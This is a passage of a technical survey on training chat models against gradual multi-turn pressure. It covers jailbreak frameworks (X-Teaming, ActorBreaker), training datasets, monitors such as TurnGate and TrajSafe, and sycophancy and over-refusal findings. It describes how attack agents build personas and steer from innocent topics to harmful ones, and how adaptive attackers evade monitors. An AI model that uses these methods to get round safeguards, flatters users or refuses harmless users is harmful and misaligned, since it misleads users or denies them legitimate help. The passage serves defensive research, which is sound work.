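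*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that fine-tuning on SafeMTData gave only narrow protection. Against a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on it, ActorBreaker succeeded on 21.4% of requests and the older Crescendo attack on 12%. The paper's own attack succeeded on 91.8%, slightly more often than against the original model (85.5%).

X-Teaming divides the work among four roles. A planner invents a person with a motive, a situation, and a route from a neutral topic to the harmful one. An attacker writes each message using the full conversation history, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When the score falls, an optimiser rewrites the message before the conversation continues. If the plan ends without success, the planner extends it based on the conversation so far. The planner also receives its earlier plans and must make new ones different.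 With the optimiser off, increasing the number of plans from 10 to 40 raised the success rate against the SafeMTData model from 70.7% to 97.6%. More plans also mean more attempts, so variety may explain only part of the rise.

Rahman and colleagues built the training set XGuard-Train by sampling 10,000 harmful aims in 13 categories and running two to five attack plans for each. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were the target models. Where an attack succeeded, they used another prompt to generate a replacement reply that declines, explains the problem and fits the flow of the conversation. XGuard-Train contains 30,695 conversations, about 18 times as many as SafeMTData, with an average of 5.1 turns each.

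They then fine-tuned two small models on general instruction data, either alone, with SafeMTData, or with 14,000 conversations from XGuard-Train. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, X-Teaming | Llama-3.1-8B, ActorBreaker | Qwen-2.5-7B, X-Teaming | Qwen-2.5-7B, ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 80.5 | 44.0 | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1 or 93.7 | 8.9 | 77.4 | 8.8 |
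| With XGuard-Train | 22.6 or 52.2 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 18.2 |

Rahman and colleagues report two values for two of the Llama entries. They mark the higher values as the result of a larger attack budget, with up to 50 plans and ten turns per request. The 80.5% baseline has no such mark, so it should probably be compared with the lower values. The headline claim that XGuard-Train gives 28.3% better resistance than SafeMTData also depends on the lower values.

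The Qwen columns don't have this problem. On Qwen, XGuard-Train roughly halved failures under X-Teaming, the attack that generated it, but lowered ActorBreaker's success rate by only three points. On Llama, the same data lowered ActorBreaker's rate by 25 points. SafeMTData helped Qwen a lot against ActorBreaker but hardly at all against X-Teaming. Each dataset protects best against the attack that generated it, and how far the protection carries over to other attacks depends on the model. On Qwen, it did not carry over to single messages, where the rate of harmful replies rose from 27.3% to 28.8% for adversarial prompts and from 10.0% to 13.1% for plain harmful prompts.

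Both datasets consist of short conversations. Successful X-Teaming attacks averaged about four turns and, depending on the model, between 1,600 and 5,300 tokens, so the training data contain no conversations close to fifty turns long.

### Situations from real use

A company with many users can start from real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a study that began with a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier measured sycophancy by whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Because relationships came up far more often than spirituality,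 they produced the most sycophantic conversations, and Anthropic concentrated its training there.

The study is relevant to gradual pressure because it tracked users' objections. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Handling pushback about relationships depends mostly on priorities rather than facts, because Claude has heard only one side of the story and can't look up whether someone's partner is manipulative. It has to put frankness above the user's wish for agreement.

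Anthropic identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and built synthetic relationship scenarios around these patterns rather than training on the conversations themselves. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave. Anthropic then tested the new model on real conversations, shared by users as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of each conversation as though it had written the earlier replies, and then continued it. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6.

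Opus 4.7 is evidently better at changing direction in the kind of conversation that earlier models handled badly. It is unclear whether the new scenarios caused the improvement. Anthropic doesn't claim they did, since many things change between model generations and it had no version trained without the scenarios to compare with. It also doesn't list the other changes. The scenarios were about relationships, but sycophancy fell in other areas of guidance as well. The training may have generalised, though a broad improvement from some other source would produce the same pattern.

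The choice of test conversations could also make the new model look better than it is. A model's failures are partly chance, so if Anthropic picks conversations because a model failed in them, even an unchanged model would do somewhat better on a second try. This would exaggerate the gain over Opus 4.6 if many of the chosen failures came from Opus 4.6, but not if they came from earlier models, since the conversations would then be new to both versions. Training one model twice, with and without the scenarios, and testing both versions on a random sample of conversations would settle both questions.

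MHJ, SafeMTData, XGuard-Train and the five-step scripts all start from harmful or offensive requests, and none targets a model's wider ranking of values. If they include rapport or emotional appeals, it is only as a way to get a harmful answer. None of the four collections covers essays, so the developer of the school's tutoring assistant has to build its own set of conversations.

### Building a set for the tutor

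The developer first writes the priority as a rule that somebody could check, with its exceptions. For the rule "Do not write work that a teacher will grade", the developer must decide how to treat outlines and sample sentences, and what happens when the school changes its instructions. Otherwise, the simulated student has no definite goal and the judge has no standard. A real deployment would have several rules, and the developer would divide the conversations among them, as Rahman and colleagues did with their categories of harm.

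The developer next combines assignments, students and patterns of pressure. Twenty assignments, ten students and five patterns give 1,000 combinations. One might pair a chemistry report with an anxious student who has an hour left, and another a history essay with a confident student who treats the assistant as a co-author. Each combination gets a hidden aim and a rough plan. The developer should use the diagnosis to choose the mix of plans. If the assistant mostly fails after it has supplied a sample sentence, more of the plans should include that step. The developer also records the assignment, student and pattern of pressure for each plan, because these labels are hard to reconstruct later.

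A simulated user then talks to the target model and must react to each reply. If the assistant offers comments at turn 6 instead of a paragraph, for example, the simulated student has to respond to that offer. X-Teaming's loop of scoring and rewriting is good at finding failures, but it produces an unusually skilled and patient simulated user. Some simulated students should give up, get bored or go back to writing the essay, as real students do. In a separate design, developers train the simulated user alongside the target model.

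The same system can play harmless students, whose sessions also belong in the training data, but simulated sessions that are too tidy can mislead badly. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a detector that flags attacks from a model's internal gradients. They set its threshold using 183 polished, mostly two-turn chats that Gemini had written about subjects like cooking and travel. At that threshold, the detector flagged more than 90% of harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user logs. The real conversations were longer and messier, and both differences may have contributed. A trained chat model isn't a gradient detector, but it could also learn to mistake long or messy conversations for attacks if all its harmless students were brief, cheerful and on topic.

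A judge model scores each reply as the conversation proceeds. For the tutor, a score of 1 could mean that the reply leaves the writing to the student, 3 that it supplies an outline or a sample sentence, and 5 that it supplies finished paragraphs. The judge needs the conversation history as well as the reply, because a corrected paragraph is fine if the student drafted it. Scoring every turn lets the developer find where the model first departed from the rule, which helps in choosing the turn to train on.

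The judge's mistakes end up in the training data. Ren and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of ten people on attacks against Llama 3 8B. The people counted 80% of the attacks as successful, GPT-4o 74%, one safety classifier 58% and another 100%. In the pipeline, the 58% classifier would leave some harmful replies in the data as acceptable, and the 100% classifier would add refusals where none belonged. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o agreed with a separate classifier in 84.5% of cases, so the two disagreed on about one label in six. Some cases are hard for any judge. Anthropic notes that in conversations about suicide and self-harm, a user's intentions are often ambiguous and the right response isn't always clear. The tutor's developer will meet milder cases, such as a student who asks for a sample introduction "for practice", and should have teachers read a sample of the judgements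 and settle the doubtful ones.

The next step is to clean the data, starting with broken runs. Of the 200 automated attacks in the experiment by Sheta and colleagues, 51 crashed when a prompt became too long, leaving only the original harmful request in each record. Counting these as attacks raised the detector's score from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.59. In a training set, they would be counted as multi-turn examples even though each contains only one message.

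Duplicates are harder to define. A common measure of variety converts each text $x_i$ into a vector $\phi(x_i)$ and averages the similarity over all pairs of $n$ texts:

$$D = 1-\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j)\big)$$

A $D$ of 0 means that all the vectors point the same way, and higher values mean more variety. X-Teaming's plans for a given harmful aim scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.28 for ActorBreaker's. Kumarappan and Mujoo report an average similarity of only 0.036 between their conversations, which would make $D$ about 0.96. This isn't comparable with the X-Teaming figures, because their measure counts distinctive words and compares conversations about different topics. Their 1,500 conversations also come from just two templates, so $D$ can be high even when the method doesn't vary. For the tutor, two sessions about different essays should count as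 near-duplicates if both go from outline to sample sentence to paragraph. The developer can compare conversations by their sequences of tactics and judge scores, and cap the number that share the same sequence.

Finally, the developer keeps some tactics and topics entirely out of training. With a random split, near-copies of the same conversation would appear in both the training and test sets, and the test would measure little more than memory. Ren and colleagues removed overlap between their 600 requests and the test requests, but they used the ActorBreaker attack in both, so the test didn't measure resistance to other attacks, a gap that X-Teaming later exposed. The tutor's developer could reserve chemistry as a topic and incremental commitment as a tactic, then test four combinations: familiar topic and tactic, new topic only, new tactic only, and both new. If failures are rare with new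 topics but common with the new tactic, the assistant has learned to recognise particular tactics. The developer has to choose what to reserve before generating any conversations, because a simulated user that is free to improvise will end up using the reserved tactic. The labels from the planning stage help, but somebody should also check the finished training conversations for that tactic.

### Histories that another model wrote

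In SafeMTData and XGuard-Train, the replies in the history came from DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Gemini, while the models in training were versions of Llama and Qwen. Such borrowed histories differ from the ones that the target model will meet. With the user's messages fixed, the chance that the target model would produce a given history before turn $t$ is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi_\theta(r_k\mid H_{k-1},q_k)$$

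where $\pi_\theta$ is the target model's probability for each reply, given the messages before it. For exact wording this is tiny even when the model did write the history. The useful question is whether it would have conceded at the same points. Suppose the tutor would follow the other model's choice 80% of the time at each of four earlier turns. It would then reach the same situation at turn 5 in about 41% of conversations, since $0.8^4\approx0.41$. The differences multiply over a conversation, so borrowed histories should become less representative as they get longer.

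Which model wrote the earlier replies in a training conversation matters more under gradual pressure, because the model's own concessions become part of the pressure. A history from a more compliant model contains many concessions that the target model would not have made and omits the unusual ones that it would. If every pressured history in training is in another model's prose, the target could also learn to be careful when the earlier replies don't sound like its own. That cue disappears in use, when the target has written the earlier replies itself.

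Preference pairs can also be mismatched to the target model if their harmful replies come from a different model. *X-Boundary* (2025) compares its method for separating harmful from harmless requests with direct preference optimisation on SafeMTData, using harmful replies from DeepSeek's chat model. Some of the training may therefore go into suppressing replies the target was unlikely to write.

Borrowed histories may be less effective than the target's own conversations, but how much less is uncertain. They do work to a degree, as the drop from 78% to 32% on Llama 3 8B shows, but neither Ren and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues trained a matching version on the target's own conversations. Ren and colleagues did run a related experiment on the user's messages. They had the attacker write all its messages in advance, against replies it had imagined, and sent them unchanged to five models.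 The attacker succeeded on 72.7% of requests on average, compared with 81.2% when it could adjust to the real replies. Adjusting included rewriting messages after a refusal, so extra attempts account for some of the difference. Messages written for imagined replies evidently remain mostly effective, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse old ones, but the experiment didn't measure what a model learns from borrowed replies. Huang and Cai found that even sibling models yield on different questions, which is a reason to expect training on borrowed replies to work somewhat less well.

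Developers should keep some training conversations in which the model didn't write the earlier replies, because deployed models encounter these too. Programmers using the API can often edit a model's earlier replies, and a user may resume an old conversation after the company has replaced the model. Anthropic's stress test deliberately creates this situation by making a new model continue from sycophantic replies that it didn't write.

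On-policy generation takes a lot of compute mainly because the developer has to repeat it. As soon as training changes the model, the existing conversations begin to reflect its behavior less accurately. A set as large as XGuard-Train has about 157,000 turns, and each needs at least one call to the simulated user, one to the target model and one to the judge, or about 470,000 calls before any planning or rewriting. A borrowed set is generated once, and later developers can download it.

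Useful failures become rarer as the target improves. Successful X-Teaming attacks needed an average of 1.34 plans against DeepSeek V3 and 11 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks on Claude were allowed more plans, but it was also the most resistant model in the comparison. Long conversations add to the computation because the model processes the whole history before each reply, unless the software stores and reuses its earlier computations. Without that reuse, if every turn adds the same amount of text $L$, a conversation of $T$ turns requires processing $L\,T(T+1)/2$. Five turns require $15L$ and fifty require $1{,}275L$, which is 85 times as much.

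A developer with a limited budget can replay the user's messages from an old set, let the current model write the replies, and switch to the simulated user when a message no longer fits. In the tutor example, this may happen early. Suppose that after one round of training the assistant declines to write the sample opening sentence at turn 5. The assistant will now rarely have conversations like the old ones that contain that sentence and the paragraph that followed. If it still gives the student a detailed outline at turn 4, the next batch of simulated students should start there.

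## Choosing the turn and the reply the model should learn

For each pressured conversation, the developer has to decide at which turn the model's behaviour should change and what it should write there. Most of the assistant's replies in the student's eight-turn conversation are fine, because the school wants it to explain topics like the monarchy's debts. If the developer has the model refuse at turn 2 because the simulated student's hidden goal was a finished essay, the model learns to refuse anyone who asks which causes mattered most. Turn 8 is too late, because the student already has three paragraphs of the essay by then.

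This is harder because the developer knows the user's hidden goal and the model never will. Up to turn 2, the student who wants an essay written and the student who is writing one have asked for the same things, so labeling them differently at that point trains the model to guess. XGuard-Train has a version of this problem. Rahman and colleagues generated its replacement refusals by telling the writing model the user's hidden goal and asking it to explain why the last message was unsafe. A model trained on these replies could learn to accuse users of aims that nothing in the conversation reveals.

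### The earliest harm-enabling turn

For harmful requests, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, base the label on what the conversation has given away so far. The earliest harm-enabling turn is the first one at which the history, the user's latest message and the reply that the model is about to send together contain enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim:

$$t^*=\min\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(H_{t-1},q_t,r_t;g)=1\}$$

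Here $g$ is the aim, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if the material is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In a harmless conversation no turn qualifies, so $t^*$ is infinite. Refusing before $t^*$ withholds help that would not yet have enabled the harm, while a refusal after $t^*$ comes too late. Because the definition includes the reply $r_t$, the same user messages can have a later or infinite $t^*$ with a model that reveals less.

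In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to protect cryptocurrency payments, then how to validate them, and at turn 3 how to imitate those checks on a fraudulent website. Turn 3 is the harm-enabling turn, but a monitor that read only the user's messages blocked turn 2, where the word "phishing" appears but the question is still about defence.

Shen and colleagues' Multi-Turn Intent Dataset (MTID) has 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. For each harmful aim, an attacking model searches a tree of possible conversations with a commercial chat model. It can propose several next questions at each point, and it backs up to another branch when it gets a refusal or a useless answer. After each answer, a judge model checks whether the branch now contains enough information to achieve the aim. Once it does, the search stops and that turn becomes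 $t^*$. The dataset has 20 conversations per aim, so it covers many routes to the same harm. The harmless conversations come from the same kind of search but start from innocent questions with similar technical vocabulary, so jargon alone doesn't distinguish the two sets.

A second model rechecked the labels and confirmed that the conversation one turn earlier was not yet sufficient. The labels are still estimates, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge, because sufficiency depends on the judge and on what the attacker already knows. For example, a trained chemist needs less from the conversation than a beginner.

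### TurnGate

Shen and colleagues used these labels to train TurnGate, a separate monitor that leaves the chat model unchanged. TurnGate is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads the conversation and the chat model's draft reply, then either passes the draft or blocks it. A block replaces the draft with a refusal and ends the conversation. They trained TurnGate first with supervised fine-tuning on the turn labels, then with reinforcement learning that penalised late, early and unnecessary blocks.

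The table shows results on held-out conversations, in per cent. The last three columns divide up the harmful conversations.

| Monitor | Harmless, blocked | Harmful, blocked at $t^*$ | Harmful, blocked early | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf classifier | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, user messages and replies | 17.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
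| GPT-5.2 with a prompt, user messages only | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on whole-conversation labels | 39.1 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned on weighted turn labels | 16.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate (the same, plus reinforcement learning) | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

The monitor with whole-conversation labels rarely missed an attack, but it blocked most attacks early and stopped 39% of harmless conversations, presumably because the label "harmful" also covered the innocent opening turns. Turn labels alone weren't enough. A Qwen model that gave every turn equal weight missed 73.8% of harmful conversations, probably because passing is the right answer at nearly every turn. Anyone who trains a target model on such labels will face the same imbalance.

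Reinforcement learning reduced the misses by 20 percentage points, but 13 of those points became early blocks and only 7 became blocks at the right turn. The paper's partial-credit scores imply that the early blocks came, on average, less than halfway to $t^*$. TurnGate also stopped one in six harmless conversations, an over-refusal rate that Shen and colleagues describe as low. Those conversations were designed to resemble attacks, so ordinary users would probably see fewer blocks.

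TurnGate transfers only partly to new subjects. A version trained on chemistry missed 11.8% of harmful chemistry conversations and blocked 2.6% of harmless ones. A version trained on cybersecurity missed 41.2% and blocked 26.1% of the same conversations. On cybersecurity conversations, the chemistry version missed 50.3% of harmful ones, compared with 20.8% for the cybersecurity version. Shen and colleagues call the loss moderate, which seems to understate it. TurnGate did lower attack success in 10 of 12 harm categories from other benchmarks, and it also helped when the chat model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it had trained on replies from GPT-5.2. It was less effective against repeated attempts. An attacker that could adapt to its blocks succeeded on 26% of aims with five attempts and on up to 68% with 25.

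### Using the labels to train the target model

For someone training the chat model, MTID's labels are more useful than TurnGate. Each harmful conversation supplies one turn, $t^*$, where the reply has to change, and several earlier turns where a helpful reply should stay as it is. The harmless conversations supply only replies to keep. The draft at $t^*$ can serve as the rejected reply in a preference pair, but the dataset has no preferred reply to match it, since TurnGate only passes or blocks. A chat model can also answer part of the question and leave out the detail that would be harmful when combined with the earlier replies.

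The developer also has to relabel $t^*$ by running the sufficiency judge again on the target model's replies, because $t^*$ depends on the replies and MTID's replies come from GPT-5.2.

Waiting until $t^*$ may not give the most resistant model. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that training target models on rewritten replies at both the final harmful turn and the earlier turns that made it possible lowered attack success more than rewriting the final turn alone. The comparison measured only attack success and general capability, so a developer who rewrites earlier turns should separately test whether the model has also begun to hold back from harmless users exploring the same subject. *TRACE* goes further and makes every turn a training example, with a labelled action that the reply has to match.

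The tutor's rule needs its own version of $t^*$ because writing an essay doesn't enable harm. The natural choice is the first reply that, together with earlier ones, writes part of the essay the teacher will grade. That is turn 6 if the school allows one sample sentence and turn 5 if it doesn't. Earlier replies count because a student could otherwise ask for one sample sentence at a time until the samples make up a paragraph. This label has the advantage of depending much less on the student's intentions than Shen and colleagues' version does, since the assistant should decline to write a graded paragraph whatever the student intends.

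### Five replies at turn 6

At turn 6 the student has a sample opening sentence and asks for the rest of the paragraph. The assistant could fully or partly decline in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "Sorry, I can't write that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't write the rest of the paragraph, because your teacher will be grading it. The argument has to be in your own words." |
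| Partial help | "Next you need evidence that the debt was out of control. Find out how much of the crown's spending went on interest, write a sentence around that figure, and I'll tell you whether it supports your opening." |
| Question about purpose | "Is this paragraph going into the essay you hand in, or is it for practice?" |
| Naming the drift | "I've already given you an outline and an opening sentence, and if I add this paragraph I'll be writing the essay for you. Let's go back to your thesis. Which cause do you think mattered most?" |

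A bare refusal is easy to write and easy for a judge model to recognise, but it may only postpone the failure. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models on 5,970 conversations in which harmless users made requests that looked harmful and then explained what they wanted. The models' first replies met between 10.5% and 37.6% of the users' legitimate needs. Outright refusals looked safest at the first turn, but conversations that began with one ended up about as harmful as the rest. The student at turn 6 will also send another message, and "I can't write that" gives the assistant nothing to build on at turn 7.

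A reason helps both students, since it tells them what the assistant will and won't do next. Developers often impose a fixed format on such replies. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, put every reply to a harmful request into one form, a short refusal statement followed by at least two sentences of explanation. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so a model can learn the stock refusal statement and little else. Varying the openings should make this less likely.

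Asking users their purpose works when the answer would change the reply. In *Useless but Safe?*, 13 of the 14 models ended up more useful after users had explained their purpose over several turns than when the models knew it from the start. But a student who wants the essay written for them can answer "for practice". The assistant should then write a sample paragraph on a different topic, which helps a student who is practicing but can't be handed in as the essay.

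A simple calculation shows why milder replies suit doubtful turns. Let $q$ be the chance that the conversation is a pressured one, $a$ the cost of the reply to a harmless user, $b$ the cost of giving way, and $e$ the share of that cost that the reply prevents. The reply is worth giving when

$$q\,e\,b>(1-q)\,a$$

If refusing a harmless user is as bad as giving way, and refusal always works, then refusing is better than giving way only when $q$ is above one half. Asking a question that burdens the harmless user a tenth as much as a refusal, and prevents half the damage, is better than giving way once $q$ is above one sixth. So a training set could reasonably have a question or partial help at turn 4, where an outline might serve either student, and a clear refusal with a reason at turn 7.

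Naming the drift especially suits gradual pressure because it refers to the whole conversation, not only the last message. It can also offend someone who meant no harm. The version in the table is less likely to offend because it describes only what the assistant has done, not the student's intentions.

### HarmAmp and its twelve actions

Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, replace the choice between answering and refusing with twelve actions. Their benchmark, HarmAmp, contains 432 harmful and 446 harmless scenarios, each with a plan of about four steps. Every harmful scenario has an aim that takes at least three stages, and the benchmark measures how often the chat model produces something harmful at any point in the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 9.8% of the harmful aims when the user stated everything in one message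 and for 86.4% when the user worked through the plan.

The twelve actions belong to TrajSafe, another separate monitor, which has 3 billion parameters. Before each reply, it either sends nothing or sends the chat model an instruction. It can tell the chat model to add a caution, ask about the user's role or authorisation, or ask where the conversation is heading. That last question comes closest to naming the drift. TrajSafe can also tell the chat model to answer in more general terms, give only the safe part of an answer, suggest a safer goal, decline one part and offer related help, or, as a last resort, refuse outright.

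Guo and colleagues trained the monitor on simulated conversations that branched at each of its decisions, so that it could learn from how different instructions turned out. The table compares the monitor with GPT-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's open safety classifier, set to screen only the user's messages. The figures are percentages of 132 harmful and 146 harmless conversations.

| Chat model | Harmful output: no monitor | Harmful output: GPT-oss-safeguard | Harmful output: TrajSafe | Harmless user refused: no monitor | Harmless user refused: GPT-oss-safeguard | Harmless user refused: TrajSafe |
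|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 29.5 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 55.5 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.4 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 62.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.4 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 12.3 | 53.4 | 15.1 |

These are strong results. The extra refusals amount to between one and four conversations per chat model, and TrajSafe also did well on scenarios from an unrelated benchmark, where it reduced Llama's harmful output from 73.1% to 15.4%. But it's unclear how much of this comes from having twelve actions. An untrained monitor with the same actions intervened in 94% of turns in Llama's harmless conversations, and Llama refused 34% of those users, so the twelve actions achieve little without training. Training a monitor in the same way with only two actions, pass and refuse, would test whether the larger set matters. The study's ablation instead removes the branching, which doubles Llama's harmful output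 to 20.5%.

The reward also gives no extra credit for gentle actions. On a harmless conversation, the monitor scores 1 for restraint if it never intervenes. A single intervention in five turns lowers that score to 0.24, whether it's a friendly question or a flat refusal. Guo and colleagues report that the trained monitor still tends to choose questions and redirection when users have harmful aims. A developer who wants the model to ask honest students an occasional question would have to make the penalty for questions smaller than the penalty for refusals.

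Guo and colleagues kept the chat models frozen, so their results are evidence about a monitor and only suggestive about training a target model. One way to transfer the behaviour would be to train the target model on replies that a chat model writes under TrajSafe's instructions, with the instructions deleted. The target model would then have to learn when to give each kind of reply, which the monitor needed reinforcement learning to get right.

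### Stopping after a concession

All of this concerns the first turn at which the model should hold back. The model will sometimes fail there and then have to continue a conversation that contains its own mistake, but the training data often has no examples of what to do next. MTID's harmful conversations end at $t^*$. In SafeMTData, Ren and colleagues replaced the first harmful answer with a refusal, so the model never trains on a history that contains a harmful answer of its own.

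*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* describes the same gap within single replies. People rarely write example replies that start out harmful and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply them either, because a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom produces a harmful beginning to recover from.

SaFeRDialogues was an early attempt to teach models to recover, though from making offensive remarks rather than from giving in to gradual pressure. Ung and colleagues found that existing models often ignored an objection or repeated the insult. Fine-tuning made the replies more apologetic and more civil. When human raters chose which of two replies was more likely to lead to a civil conversation, they preferred the fine-tuned model to the original by 83% to 17%, and had no significant preference between it and human writers. But in every dialogue,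 the other speaker points out the mistake. A person applying pressure wants the mistake to continue and won't object, so the model has to detect it without being told. A model could also apologise without stopping, as a tutor would if it apologised for writing the first paragraph and then wrote the second.

More recent tests leave out the objection. In the sycophancy test that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on, the model had to continue conversations in which it had apparently already flattered the user. Anthropic explains that Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, which makes it harder to change course. The result is evidence about candour, which is one part of how a model ranks its values. Anthropic also runs this kind of test on real conversations about suicide and self-harm that have drifted in a concerning direction.

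*Self-ReSET* (2026) studies how a model recovers from mistakes in its private reasoning, before it replies. It argues that reinforcement learning teaches recovery better than fixed expert examples do, because the expert's mistakes and corrections differ from the model's own. If the same is true across turns, the tutor would learn best from its own failed conversations. The developer would keep the paragraph the tutor wrote at turn 6 as context but train only on the reply at turn 7, because training on the whole transcript would also reinforce the concession. A good reply at turn 7 might be, "I shouldn't have written that paragraph, and I won't write the next two. Try the first one again in your own words and I'll comment on it." This answers the student's argument, since having broken the rule once is no reason to break it again.

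Two other kinds of example would keep the model from applying the lesson too broadly. In one, the student claims that the assistant has already written a paragraph when it has only commented on the student's draft, and the assistant corrects the claim without apologising. In the other, the assistant did write the paragraph, but the student now asks what the Estates-General was, and the assistant should simply answer. TrajSafe behaved this way when a parent alternated between asking how to spy on a teenager's phone and asking about open parental controls. It intervened on the two requests for spying but not on the other three.

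Recovery matters more for some priorities than for others. Once the model has given information that enables harm, a later refusal can't take it back. Recovery helps more in the tutoring example, because the student still has most of the essay to write.

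## Including persuasion that the model should accept

In most of the training conversations described so far, anyone who tries to change the model's mind is pushing for a change it should resist. A model can score perfectly on such data by never changing its mind. In preference optimisation, the model keeps its position in every preferred reply and gives it up in every rejected one, so the loss falls just as far whether the model learns to weigh reasons or to ignore them.

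The fine-tuning template in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) covers only persuasion that the model should resist. In each example, someone argues for a wrong answer to a factual question, and the model's scripted reply gives the right answer, names the persuasion tactic and maintains its position.

The training set also needs conversations in which the model makes a mistake or misapplies a rule, the user gives a good reason to change, and the preferred reply accepts it. Without them, the model may become stubborn, which is a separate fault from being suspicious of users who aren't trying to persuade anybody. Matched harmless conversations don't address stubbornness, because the student who writes their own essay never asks the assistant to reconsider anything.

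### Pressure, facts and arguments

Suppose the tutoring assistant has declined to write a sample paragraph. If the student applies pressure without giving reasons, by pleading or saying that other tutors do it, the assistant shouldn't change its answer. A new fact could change the answer, such as a notice from the school that the exercise is ungraded practice. So could a sound argument about how the rule applies, even without new facts. For example, the student might point out that the sample is about the Russian Revolution and the essay is about the French one, so the teacher will never grade the sample. The assistant should then write the sample, because the rule never covered it.

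It is hard for a chat model to decide which facts to accept, because it often has only the user's word for them. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a reference note after they had answered a question wrongly. The models corrected 7 to 15 percentage points fewer of their mistakes when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion. It is reasonable to trust a user's claim somewhat less than a reference note, since users can be wrong or lying. The tutor's developer could train the assistant to accept that an assignment is ungraded if it is listed that way on the school's assignment page, but not on the student's word alone.

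*Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that even a challenge with no reasons can prompt a model to correct its own mistake if the model has room to reason before answering. So the preferred reply to "Are you sure?" may include a second look at the question, as long as the model keeps or changes its answer based on what it finds.

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the effects of evidence and pressure by using four versions of each of 36 scenarios, with and without a relevant fact and with and without a push towards the same conclusion. Guo and Cui found that instructions to resist pressure sometimes made a model move away from the conclusion being pushed. A test that only counts how often the model goes along would score this as resistance, although pressure is still changing the answer. An AI tutor with this fault might start criticising a good thesis because the student insisted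 it was good.

### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced the idea of training on good and bad persuasion together. Its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), starts with trivia questions that have known answers. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, first answer each question separately, because a model that is shown the other's answer tends to copy it. They then argue. When persuading, a model writes one message that uses logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that claims expertise. When responding, it writes one reply under instructions to stand firm and another under instructions to agree. Each message starts its own branch, so every question produces a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or when it reaches four messages.

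Each message $y$ then gets a score:

$$s(y)=\mathrm{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'}s(y')$$

where $\mathrm{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the message gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the messages that directly continue from it. A message therefore earns credit for being right and for leading to right answers later. When two replies to the same history give different answers, the higher-scoring one becomes the preferred reply in a preference pair.

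For example, one question is when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, and the right answer is 1931. Training should favor the reply that stands firm if the model has said 1931 and its partner argues for 1998, and the reply that gives way if the dates are swapped. A model that always stands firm, or always gives way, will get one of these two cases wrong.

The trees produced more examples of rightly standing firm than of rightly giving way, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues discarded some of the former to balance the two. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies and then applied DPO to the pairs. For comparison, they trained other copies only to resist or only to accept. In half of the test conversations, a persuader tried to talk the model out of a correct answer, and in the other half the persuader tried to correct a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of each half that the models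 got right, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Mistral-7B, kept right answer | Mistral-7B, accepted correction | Llama-3.1-8B, kept right answer | Llama-3.1-8B, accepted correction | Llama-3.1-70B, kept right answer | Llama-3.1-70B, accepted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 65.6 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Accept-only | 20.9 | 62.6 | 27.6 | 57.4 | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resist-only | 64.7 | 22.4 | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
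| PBT | 53.0 | 59.2 | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

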